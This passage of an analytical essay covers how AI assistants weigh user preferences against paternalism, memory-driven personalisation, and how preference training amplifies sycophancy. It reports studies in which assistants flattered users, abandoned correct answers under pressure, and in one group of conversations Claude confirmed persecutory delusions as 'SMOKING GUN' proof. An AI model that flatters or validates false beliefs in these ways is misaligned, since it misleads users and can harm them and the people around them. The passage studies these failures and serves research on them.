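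Other philosophers have asked whether anyone may interfere with people to improve their beliefs. Alvin Goldman introduced the term "epistemic paternalism" in 1991 for withholding evidence from people to make them more likely to believe the truth. Courts do this when they keep evidence of a defendant's past crimes from jurors who might give it too much weight, though that rule mainly protects defendants. In 2013, Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defined the term more broadly, as any interference with a person's inquiry that is done without consulting them and aims to improve their beliefs. He defends some of these practices, arguing that people underestimate their own biases and so won't adopt safeguards voluntarily. Critics such as Emma Bullock doubt that better beliefs alone could justify the interference.

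On Ahlstrom-Vij's definition, even a one-sentence correction might count as epistemic paternalism if the user has asked the assistant to leave out caveats. It is a very mild case, since the correction gives the user more to think about and they can ignore it. An assistant can often avoid the problem by asking whether the user wants to hear about a risk. Withholding evidence is harder to defend. To keep an answer short, an assistant may leave out the weak studies linking statins to muscle pain. But if it leaves them out because it expects the user to overreact, it is practicing the epistemic paternalism Goldman described.

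The five questions fare differently against these objections:

- **False statements.** This question survives, because declining to lie doesn't depend on the user's own good. The user remains free to believe whatever they like.
- **Cost.** Mill relies on this distinction himself. Almost any choice affects someone else a little, so he counted harm to others only where a person injures them or breaks a definite obligation to them. Without some such limit, the statin user's relatives could veto the decision.
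- **Gravity.** When only the user would suffer, a grave risk is not enough to justify refusing, because that would be hard paternalism. It does justify taking more care to find out whether the choice is voluntary, as Feinberg proposed.
- **Quality of the preference.** This survives as soft paternalism, but an assistant needs some evidence besides the choice itself. If it treats every unwise choice as a sign of confusion, it has returned to hard paternalism. Stability matters least, since people may act on a passing wish when they can undo the result.
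- **Confidence.** Mill's argument makes this question more important, because an assistant usually knows much less about the user than the neighbours and officials he had in mind.

A hard paternalist can point out that most people accept seat belt laws, even for drivers who fully understand the risk. But elected legislatures pass those laws, and the laws hardly burden drivers. A company that trains an assistant has no comparable mandate.

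### How often users hand over their judgement

A January 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues offers some evidence on how often users' beliefs and choices may stop being their own. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

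A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. In a severe case of reality distortion, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. In a severe case of action distortion, the user handed over many decisions in different areas of life. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

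| What the researchers rated | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability of the user | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle in the paper, and 9.5% in Anthropic's chart, compared with under 1% of those about software. Signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of all conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets following advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

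Most users asked Claude "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?" and accepted the answer, rather than resisting pressure from it. Where beliefs were at risk, the usual cause was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had scripted, then came back with regrets such as "it wasn't me".

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when users showed signs of having made judgements or taken actions that conflicted with their values. It stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't noticed the beliefs were false. A user's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that their preference is informed.

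In the same ratings data, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether Claude changed, people began using it differently, or different people began leaving ratings. They also tested a reward model on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Picking the replies it scored highest didn't much change how often replies were disempowering.

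The severe rates are less certain than they look. Over 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this measure counts rating a moderate case "severe" as a success. If the model wrongly rated about one in six moderate cases of belief distortion as severe, those errors would account for the entire severe figure. The study also covers only Claude and examines each conversation separately, so it can't follow a person over time.

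The definitions are debatable too. The test of the reward model counted directly answering someone who had delegated a value judgement as disempowering. By that standard, telling the user who hid their job loss that hiding it was wrong might also be disempowering. Yet someone can ask for a judgement, think it over and reject it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to someone is not always a problem, but a single transcript rarely shows what the user did with the answer.

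### Leaving out a drug's risks

Suppose a user has just been prescribed methotrexate, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, and writes: "Tell me how to take it, but leave out the side effects. Reading about them makes me anxious." The assistant would not be saying anything false by leaving them out, provided it doesn't present the answer as complete. Any harm from the omission would fall on the user, who has given a sensible reason, since expecting side effects is sometimes enough to cause them.

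If a user with arthritis asks about methotrexate but doesn't want to hear about side effects, the assistant should comply only in part. Patients with arthritis usually take the drug once a week, and taking it every day by mistake can be fatal. The assistant can skip the nausea and mouth ulcers, but it should stress the weekly dose and list the few symptoms that call for urgent help. It should also say that it has left out the other side effects and that a pharmacist can go through them. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI similarly promises ChatGPT users easy access to safety-critical information.

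Mill approved of compulsory warning labels on poisons because, he wrote, a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the product is poisonous. His claim is too broad, since some people reasonably prefer not to know about a remote risk they can do nothing about. But it fits the weekly dose well, because anyone who wants to take a drug safely wants to know how often to take it.

An anxious user who asks for a shorter list may abandon a drug they need if the assistant recites the whole leaflet, but could die if it omits the warning about the weekly dose. A shorter list that keeps this warning avoids both mistakes. It would not be enough if the user wanted to hand the instructions to other patients, who never asked for a shorter list.

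### Praising a weak manuscript

A user pastes in the first chapters of a novel and writes, "I'm sending this to agents tomorrow. Tell me it's brilliant." If the assistant finds the chapters weak, it would be lying if it called them brilliant. The harm is modest but not entirely reversible, because an agent who has rejected a book may not want to see it again. The user presumably also wants to know whether the book is ready, so the request for praise may not be fully informed.

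The assistant could praise what works, such as the dialogue, and add one sentence on the most serious problem, such as a story that doesn't start until chapter three. It could then offer a full critique. It should present its criticism as one reader's opinion, because readers judge fiction differently and an assistant trained on conventional books may undervalue an unusual one.

The answer changes if the user writes, "I finished my novel today after ten years. No notes, please, I just want to celebrate." Finishing a novel is an achievement however good the book is, so the assistant can congratulate the user sincerely. A critique would spoil the occasion and might discourage someone who was going to revise the book anyway. If the user asks for a back-cover blurb, the assistant can write glowing copy, because readers know that blurbs are advertising, but it shouldn't make up a quotation from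 a reviewer.

### Confirming a persecutory delusion

Suppose a user writes: "My employer and my neighbours are working together to watch me. Yesterday a colleague wore the same jacket as a man at my bus stop. Confirm that this is real." The assistant should decline because it has no grounds for confirming it. Confirmation could also harm other people if it leads the user to confront the colleague or a neighbour. The belief may be a symptom of an illness, in which case the request is a poor guide to what the user would want when well.

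Sharma and colleagues describe a group of conversations in which Claude did the opposite. Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, it treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof of a conspiracy, using phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users took each confirmation as further proof and built more elaborate theories on it. Elsewhere in the study, people who had adopted such beliefs sent confrontational messages or ended relationships.

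However, an assistant can't diagnose anyone from a message, and some people really are being followed. A user who writes that a violent former partner keeps appearing outside their office is describing something quite common. Treating this as a delusion could leave a victim without help and confirm their fear that nobody would believe them. That user needs advice about keeping a record, checking their phone for tracking software and contacting the police or a domestic abuse service.

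The user with the jacket story might receive this reply:

> That sounds frightening. I can't confirm it, and similar jackets don't show that two people know each other. Are you safe right now, and have you been able to sleep? I'd talk to a doctor soon, and to someone you trust today. If it would help, we can check which apps have access to your location.

The reply takes the fear seriously without endorsing the explanation, as OpenAI has asked its models to do since October 2025. It doesn't argue over every detail or tell the user they are ill. If the user mentions suicide or plans to hurt someone, immediate safety comes first. Sharma and colleagues make the same exception to their concern for users' independence.

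### A standing instruction never to be challenged

A user might write, "From now on, never disagree with me or question my decisions." Many people who write this are probably tired of unrequested advice, and they have a point. An assistant that questions every choice is irritating, and users who see constant warnings may stop reading them and miss an important one.

But the instruction to let mistakes pass also covers conversations that haven't happened yet. The user can't know which future mistakes they are asking the assistant to ignore, so their preference about those mistakes can't be informed. Mill argued that nobody may sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would give up the freedom that justifies respecting people's choices. The comparison is strained, since the user can cancel the instruction in seconds. It fits better if they rely on the assistant to tell them when they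 have made a mistake, because then they would see no reason to cancel.

The assistant should comply in part and immediately explain the limits. It could agree to stop questioning the user's tastes and decisions, but say that it will still point out factual errors that could seriously hurt the user or someone else. If the user later asks it to plan a weekend of fasting, it should do so without lecturing. If they mention that they take insulin, it should warn them that fasting without adjusting the dose can cause dangerously low blood sugar.

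### Legal duties towards minors and users in crisis

Some laws dictate part of an answer regardless of what the user prefers. New York's Article 47, in force since November 2025, applies to AI companions, which are systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, operators must have a protocol to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and direct the user to crisis services. They face penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A user who writes "don't give me a hotline, just talk to me" can't switch off the referral, but this duty doesn't prevent the companion from continuing to talk, and giving only a phone number could leave the user feeling dismissed.

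California's SB 243 has imposed similar duties since January 2026, and laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027, as Gluck (2026) reports. Of the three laws, only California's requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that a law California enacted in September 2026 limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A teenager's request to keep such a conversation private therefore can't by itself determine whether a parent is told. The alert could save a life, but some teenagers who expect it may say nothing, and it could make things worse for those who are afraid of a parent.

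New York's Article 48, signed on 28 October 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027, regulates the content of answers to minors more directly. According to the Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), a covered system may not flatter a minor or act sycophantically, encourage them to keep their conversations secret, or present opinions as its own, even if the minor asks for them. The law's definition of "AI companion" is broad enough to include many general chatbots, though it excludes some customer service, research and technical tools.

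The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* points out that the law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy. Suppose a 15-year-old asks an assistant to call a weak short story brilliant. Complying would probably be unlawful flattery, but "I think the ending is weak" might be an unlawful opinion. The safest answer would assess the story against a school's marking criteria, or point out that the ending never explains who sent the letter. That might be useful feedback, but a cautious company could decide it is simpler to stop discussing minors' stories. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which opposed an earlier version of the bill, warned that it would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. Nobody will be able to test the lobby group's prediction against the final law until 2027.

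## Adapting answers to one user over time

A user who hates taking daily pills shouldn't have to say so in every conversation about their health. An assistant that remembers this can take it into account in later advice. But it may also remember that the user was convinced statins don't work, and bring that belief into an answer months later, when the user may have changed their mind.

### How a preference reaches a later answer

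Users can write some preferences on a settings page, as with ChatGPT's custom instructions. They mention others in passing, and the model can reread these until the conversation ends. To carry them into new conversations, a memory system extracts short statements from the chat, such as "dislikes daily pills", stores them, and adds some or all of them to the text the model reads before it answers. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that popular assistants usually add the same set of memories at the start of every conversation. Other systems retrieve only the memories that resemble the new question, and some condense everything into a written profile.

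A developer can also fit a reward model to one person's choices between answers, but this produces no written record of the person's preferences. If the model learns to favour answers that play down the user's mistakes, the user can't easily discover this, whereas they could find and delete a written note such as "dislikes daily pills".

### Whether memory makes models more sycophantic

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students at American colleges, who each sent an average of about 90 messages to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten conflicts adapted from r/AmITheAsshole. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all ten. They counted a model's reply as sycophantic if it didn't even suggest that the person had done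 something wrong. The table shows the rate of sycophantic replies with no context, and how many percentage points it rose when the model had a student's conversations or a profile distilled from them.

| Model | No context | With past conversations | With a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
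| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues suspect had more influence than the information about the user. Even synthetic conversations with no personal details raised the rate by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The Llama figures are the least reliable, because the model produced nonsense after many of the longer contexts, which the researchers had to exclude. They built the profiles with a simple method from earlier research, so commercial memory features may do better or worse.

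The students also rated how closely short explanations of government policy reflected their politics. Adding their conversations made no significant difference by itself. But the better a model could infer a student's politics, the more closely its explanations matched them, by up to about half a point on a four-point scale. Whether this is sycophancy is debatable, since the prompt asked for one policy the government could adopt and no choice of policy is neutral. But the students hadn't asked for a slant, and in ordinary use they would have had no second explanation to compare with the first.

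Memory systems can also do harm by leaving things out. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user defends a mistaken scientific or moral view and the assistant politely corrects it. They then asked five models a related question, giving them either the whole conversation or only what a commercial memory system had kept of it. They counted how often a model that had been right without any context switched to the user's wrong answer.

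On moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 1.6% of the time when it had the whole conversation and 40.2% of the time when it had memories from a system called Mem0. GPT-5.2 went from 6.1% to 41.0%, and Kimi K2.5 from 16.2% to 69.8%. The dataset leaves out controversial norms, so these questions were not contested. On science questions, memory systems usually increased switching by only a few percentage points, and one of the 15 combinations of model and memory system slightly reduced it.

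Mem0, which draws mainly on what the user said, kept little more than one short statement from each moral conversation. The switching rate was therefore almost the same whether the simulated assistant had agreed with the user (43.7%) or firmly contradicted them (42.1%). With Zep, a system that seems to retain more of the assistant's side, contradiction reduced switching from 24.8% to 15.7%. With Mem0, switching fell to 6.9% if the user had conceded the point during the conversation.

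Bensal and colleagues then replaced Mem0's statements with a prose summary of both sides of the conversation. Switching on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and accuracy on a separate recall test rose from 73.6% to 75.7%. Warning the model that memories might be misconceptions reduced switching only to 26.5% and slightly lowered recall. The summaries had no way of reconciling new information with old, so they would probably work less well over many months.

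Keeping the whole conversation doesn't always protect a model. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, found that the small model Qwen3-8B answered 49.1% of objective questions correctly without memory but only 30.6% with the full dialogue. Bensal and colleagues' results may differ because their conversations contained a correction. In a preliminary test by Xiang and colleagues, adding a single misleading memory, such as a user recalling being taught at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56.1% to 40.2%. The researchers had chosen statements that were wrong, but part of that fall may still be reasonable updating, since a model that is right only 56% of the time has some reason to listen to the user.

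Pulipaka and colleagues report far higher failure rates. Across 18 models, the median was 97% for sycophancy caused by memories and 53% for bringing irrelevant memories into an answer. But they searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these figures don't show how often models fail in everyday use. Their comparison between models is more informative. GPT-5.2 misused memories least, while Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using relevant ones. A developer who measured only misuse could get a good score by making a model ignore everything it knew about the user.

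*When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports a similar problem with factual questions. It attributes the errors to user profiles, which bias the model towards answers that suit the user, rather than to gaps in the model's knowledge.

### What belongs in a profile

| Kind of entry | Example | What it may change later |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Prefers three-sentence answers | The length of replies to this user |
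| Knowledge | Trained as a nurse | Which terms to explain |
| Goal | Wants to lower their heart risk | Which options to discuss first |
| Stated value | Hates taking daily pills | How much the burden of a drug counts |
| Disputed belief | Thinks statins prevent nothing | How to explain the evidence, but not the evidence itself |
| Passing mood | Was angry with their doctor in May | Nothing, once it has passed |

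Even a useful entry has a limited scope. In one of Xiang and colleagues' examples, a user who likes concise writing asks for help with a team report, and the assistant should still include the details the report requires.

One reason to leave disputed beliefs out of a profile is that models readily treat them as premises. But an assistant that forgets the user's view of statins may explain the same trials every time the subject comes up. An entry would be safer if it included the date, the speaker and the assistant's reply: "In March, the user said statins prevent nothing; the assistant described trials that found a benefit." Bensal and colleagues' results suggest that the reply matters most.

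Memory systems can also make a claim look more certain than it was. "I think my risk is about 12%" can easily be stored as "ten-year risk: 12%", and a user's claim to be a nurse can be stored as fact. Storing a claim doesn't make it more likely to be true, so an assistant should give it the weight it deserved when the user made it.

How long a system should keep an entry in a user's profile depends on what the entry describes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes four layers of preference: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and values. Immediate wants can change within hours, while values often last for years. The system can keep "hates daily pills" until the user says otherwise, but a goal should expire when the user reaches or abandons it. A risk score needs a date, because the user gets older and doctors adopt new calculators.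 When a user corrects an entry, the system should replace the entry and anything it inferred from it. If the system only adds the correction, it may later retrieve the old version.

Users can correct a profile only if they can see it. Jain and colleagues suggest that chatbots display the profile at the top of the screen, show which details influenced each answer, and let people turn personalisation down for a particular task. Many users would probably stop looking after a while, so when an entry could change a decision, the assistant should mention it in the answer, for example by writing, "I've assumed you still want to avoid daily pills."

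### A personal reward with a floor

A reward model fitted to one user could score each answer by adding up its qualities, with weights that reflect how much this user cares about each one:

reward = w₁ × brevity + w₂ × warmth + w₃ × accuracy

Suppose user A has weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and user B has weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Both send the statin message, and the system scores three possible answers from 0 to 10 on each quality.

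| Answer | Brevity | Warmth | Accuracy | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full account of the trials | 3 | 5 | 10 | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| Short, kind correction | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| "You're right, statins do nothing" | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2.8 | 8.2 |

User B gets the false answer because its warmth and brevity make up for its inaccuracy. The system can prevent this by discarding every answer that scores below 7 for accuracy before it applies the personal weights. User A then still gets the full account, and B gets the short correction. Setting a minimum weight for accuracy would be less dependable, because other qualities could still outweigh a false statement in the sum unless accuracy had most of the weight, which would leave little to personalise.

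B's low weight for accuracy may not reflect what B wants. The system would have learned it from B's choices, and someone who doesn't notice the errors in the answers they pick will appear not to care about errors. The floor should apply to what the assistant sincerely asserts, so B can still ask for fiction or a one-sided essay. Misleading omissions should also count as inaccuracy, or the system could meet the floor by leaving out whatever B dislikes.

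A floor on each answer still isn't enough, because an assistant can mislead someone with true statements, as the chatbot did in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle. Kanwal and Tran propose a constraint on the user's beliefs instead. For beliefs that shape a person's preferences, the expected factual error should not grow from one step to the next:

E[error at t + 1] ≤ error at t

They apply this only to factual errors, not to moral disagreements. It would catch the chatbot that confirmed wrong guesses, but it is much harder to check than a floor because a developer would have to know what users believe.

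### Preferences that an assistant helps to change

Someone who uses an assistant every day may come to want different things because of it. Suppose a novelist asks for feedback on each new chapter, and the assistant gives mostly praise. After some months the novelist finds criticism harsh, and rates the options differently:

| Kind of feedback | Rating at first | Rating after months of praise |
|---|---|---|
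| Criticism | 8 | 3 |
| Praise | 4 | 9 |
| None | 5 | 5 |

If developers train the assistant to get high ratings eventually, it has an incentive to praise the user from the start, because early praise creates a preference for praise that it can later satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) argues that existing training methods may systematically encourage this kind of influence.

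Their argument uses an extension of a standard model. A Markov decision process consists of states S, actions A, the probabilities T of moving between states, and a single reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores each move. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

θ, an element of Θ, represents what the person currently cares about. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, and the same action can score 4 under one θ and 9 under another. The model doesn't specify which score counts. According to Kanwal and Tran's summary, learning from people's demonstrations favours their early preferences, learning from their feedback favours later ones, and maximising engagement favours what they want at the moment.

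Carroll and colleagues consider a cautious criterion, under which a system's behaviour must be at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function. For the novelist, praise fails by the first set of ratings (4 against 5) and criticism fails by the second (3 against 5), so only silence passes. Kanwal and Tran object that the criterion would often recommend inaction in practice. They think influence on preferences is unavoidable and often harmless, and that developers should limit it instead of trying to eliminate it. Besides the rule about factual error, they propose four constraints:

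- The system should not create lasting conflict between the layers of a person's preferences.
- The person should endorse how things went when they look back.
- The system should not change preferences too much or too fast.
- When the system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

The novelist shows why the second constraint needs the third. Looking back after months of praise, they would endorse it. Kanwal and Tran limit the change by comparing the preferences a person would be expected to have with the system, at each time t, with those they would have under some baseline. If D(t) is the distance between the two, then

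D(t) ≤ δ at every t, and D(0) + D(1) + … + D(T) ≤ B

where δ limits the size of the gap at any one time and B limits the total. The baseline might be minimal intervention, or a human tutor if the system is teaching someone. A developer could approximate the first of these by switching memory off for a random group of users and checking whether their preferences diverge from everyone else's.

Kanwal and Tran sketch a method but don't say how to measure preferences or where to set δ and B. They also accept that no intervention is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction, whose preferences may need to change. The limits apply to change in either direction, so an assistant that holds a user to an old profile, as in Tomašev and colleagues' model, would also be influencing them by preventing a change that would otherwise have happened.

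### Whether an earlier instruction binds

Suppose a user decides to take the statin and writes in January, "Don't let me talk myself out of this." In July they write, "I'm sick of these pills. Help me stop." Normally a later instruction should replace an earlier one, because the user has had more experience and will live with the result. But the most recent wish isn't always the best guide. Research that Kanwal and Tran review shows that people often plan to wait for a larger benefit, then choose the immediate one when the time comes. The user seems to have foreseen this in January.

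The assistant should remind the user of the January instruction and ask whether anything has changed, such as a side effect. If they still want to stop taking the medicine, it should help them do so safely. The earlier instruction justifies a reminder, but it doesn't give the assistant authority to overrule a competent adult about their medicine. A preference the assistant only inferred from past behaviour justifies even less, and an explicit request should override it immediately.

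A reminder is also appropriate when the assistant itself may have caused the change. If the novelist asks for only praise from now on, the assistant can mention that they originally wanted criticism, then do as they ask.

### What people say they want

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 answers to an open question in PRISM, a survey of English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. The question asked people to write two to five sentences telling an AI model how to behave. One researcher coded every answer against an adapted list of human values, noting whether the person wanted each value, rejected it or had mixed feelings. A second researcher coded a tenth of the answers, and the two agreed only moderately (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.49).

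Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Nobody rejected truthfulness, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side of an argument, and some wanted facts that others find offensive.

The most widely rejected quality was being "influential", which 18% opposed, many because they wanted to make their own decisions. The researchers used the same code for complaints about bias, so the share who specifically object to systems that try to influence them is probably lower. But it could also be higher, because people wrote only what came to mind, and some who dislike influence may not have mentioned it.

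People disagreed about other qualities. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% didn't. Some asked for emotional support, while others found a human-sounding machine "very creepy". Of the 11% who mentioned restrictions on content, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them, often calling them censorship. Opinions on personalisation also differed. About 12% wanted some form of customisation, including different behaviour for different tasks, while 1% explicitly didn't want a model to adapt to them.

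Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 of the survey's conversations with AI models. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. A reward model trained on those choices would have learned to give accuracy less weight, even though people ask for truthfulness more than anything else.

### Personalisation within bounds

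Kirk and colleagues proposed "personalisation within bounds", which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe as letting people adapt a model to their liking as long as it doesn't break certain community values or rules. The survey supports both parts of this idea. Any single level of human-likeness would displease many people, and one user can have a warm assistant without affecting another who wants a plain one. But a user who removes restrictions on content may harm someone else.

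Because many people ask for accuracy, it should limit how far an assistant adapts to a user, but only on questions that evidence can settle. On other questions, users can reasonably choose whether to see the expert consensus first or several competing views. One respondent wanted answers that agreed with their religious viewpoints. An assistant could plan meals and holidays around that person's religion and explain its teachings, but it shouldn't change what it reports about the age of the Earth.

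Somebody still has to set the bounds, and a community's rules can be hard on its own minorities. For example, a person leaving a strict religious group may need information that the group doesn't want its members to have. This is a reason to limit the bounds to norms that nearly everyone accepts, like the norms for an assistant's role discussed earlier. The bounds should also cover adaptation that users never asked for. OpenAI's promise not to let personalisation override its rules on objectivity is one such bound, and Jain and colleagues' results on political explanations suggest why it is needed.

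## Training a model to weigh preferences properly

A developer can write down sensible limits and still release a model that flatters people, because a model's behaviour depends mostly on its training. Training usually has three main stages: the model learns to predict text, then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and finally to produce answers that people or other models rate highly. Many researchers blame the last stage for sycophancy, and a short calculation shows how it could turn a slight bias among raters into a strong one in the model. However, many models seem to be sycophantic before they reach that stage.

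### From comparisons to a reward

Suppose raters compare two replies to the statin user. One agrees that statins prevent nothing, and the other politely corrects the belief. A reward model converts such choices into a score, or reward, for each answer. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. The difference between the rewards is the logarithm of the odds that raters choose A. If raters prefer the agreeable wrong answer 60% of the time, the odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so the reward for that answer is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

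The developer then trains the assistant to maximise

average reward − λ × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities for different answers have moved from the starting model's. The penalty weight, λ, sets how much that movement costs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the known solution to this problem:

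new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / λ)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the wrong answer's advantage of ln 1.5 multiplies its odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the starting model gave that answer 10% of the time, its odds rise from 1/9 to about 6.4, so the trained model gives it about 86% of the time.

| How often raters choose the wrong answer | Its share after training, λ = 1 | Its share after training, λ = 0.1 |
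|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 51% | 10% | 14% |
| 55% | 12% | 45% |
| 60% | 14% | 86% |

Training exaggerates whatever the raters lean towards. If they choose the correct answer 60% of the time, the trained model almost never gives the wrong one.

The example assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly, that training reaches the best solution, and that nothing else in the reward, such as a bonus for accuracy, favours the correct answer. Real training departs from all four assumptions, so the 86% illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

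Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia also give a version for any number of answers:

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the starting share of agreeable wrong answers, m₁ is the average of e^(reward / λ) among them, m₀ is the same average among the other answers, and Z is the average over all answers. If p is close to zero, training has little to amplify, so a model with high confidence in the correct answer is fairly safe, though a starting share of 0.1% would still grow to about 5% in the example. Because the exponential gives the highest rewards most of the influence, a few very persuasive agreeable answers can increase sycophancy even if agreeable answers have lower rewards on average. A developer who compares only average rewards would miss this.

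Developers can also use a reward model without further training by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. In the example, this method selects the wrong answer whenever at least one candidate gives it. With 16 candidates, the chance of that is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. The size of the raters' bias makes no difference, because the wrong answer needs only a slightly higher score to be selected.

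### Whether raters reward agreement

Much of the case against relying on raters comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset, used GPT-4 to label how each pair differed on 23 features, and estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. A single feature changed the probability of a choice by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

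The same researchers then wrote prompts stating 266 common misconceptions and scored possible replies with the reward model behind Claude 2. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because the researchers had selected each sycophantic reply from 4,096 candidates and the crowdworkers couldn't look anything up. The results suggest that a correction should include a reason, and that raters need time and sources to judge difficult claims.

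Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets and found results close to the 60% in the worked example. Leaving out ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in about 59% of comparisons in two of the datasets and 52% in the third. But many of the users were right, so these figures don't show how often raters prefer a wrong answer. High stakes had no consistent effect on this preference. When the stakes were high, the gap in favour of agreeable answers grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in the Chatbot Arena dataset but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points in Anthropic's.

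Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared how people rated four versions of the same GPT-5.4-mini assistant. One had no special instructions, and the others were instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. Naveed and Fain first tested how often each version still had the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Then 200 people, each using one version, discussed three policy questions with it, such as whether a four-day week should become standard.

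| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Accuracy without pressure (a different test) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 53.0% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 54.3% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 53.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 53.6% |

On five-point scales, people rated the objective version 0.78 points lower for respect than the version with no instructions, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the version with no instructions. If these results hold more widely, training on such ratings would push a model away from objectivity but do little to make it more sycophantic than it is by default.

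Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in discussions of contested policies, where no version could be simply right, so the study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked the objective version's tone. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions to improve emails they had written. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions, so the less popular assistant was no less useful, at least for an easy task.

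### How much comes from the earlier stages

If biased raters were the main cause, sycophancy should be low until a model starts learning from preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* with OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, small open models whose developers have released a version from each stage of training. The table averages the results across the three models.

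| Test | After learning to predict text | After example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Social sycophancy | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

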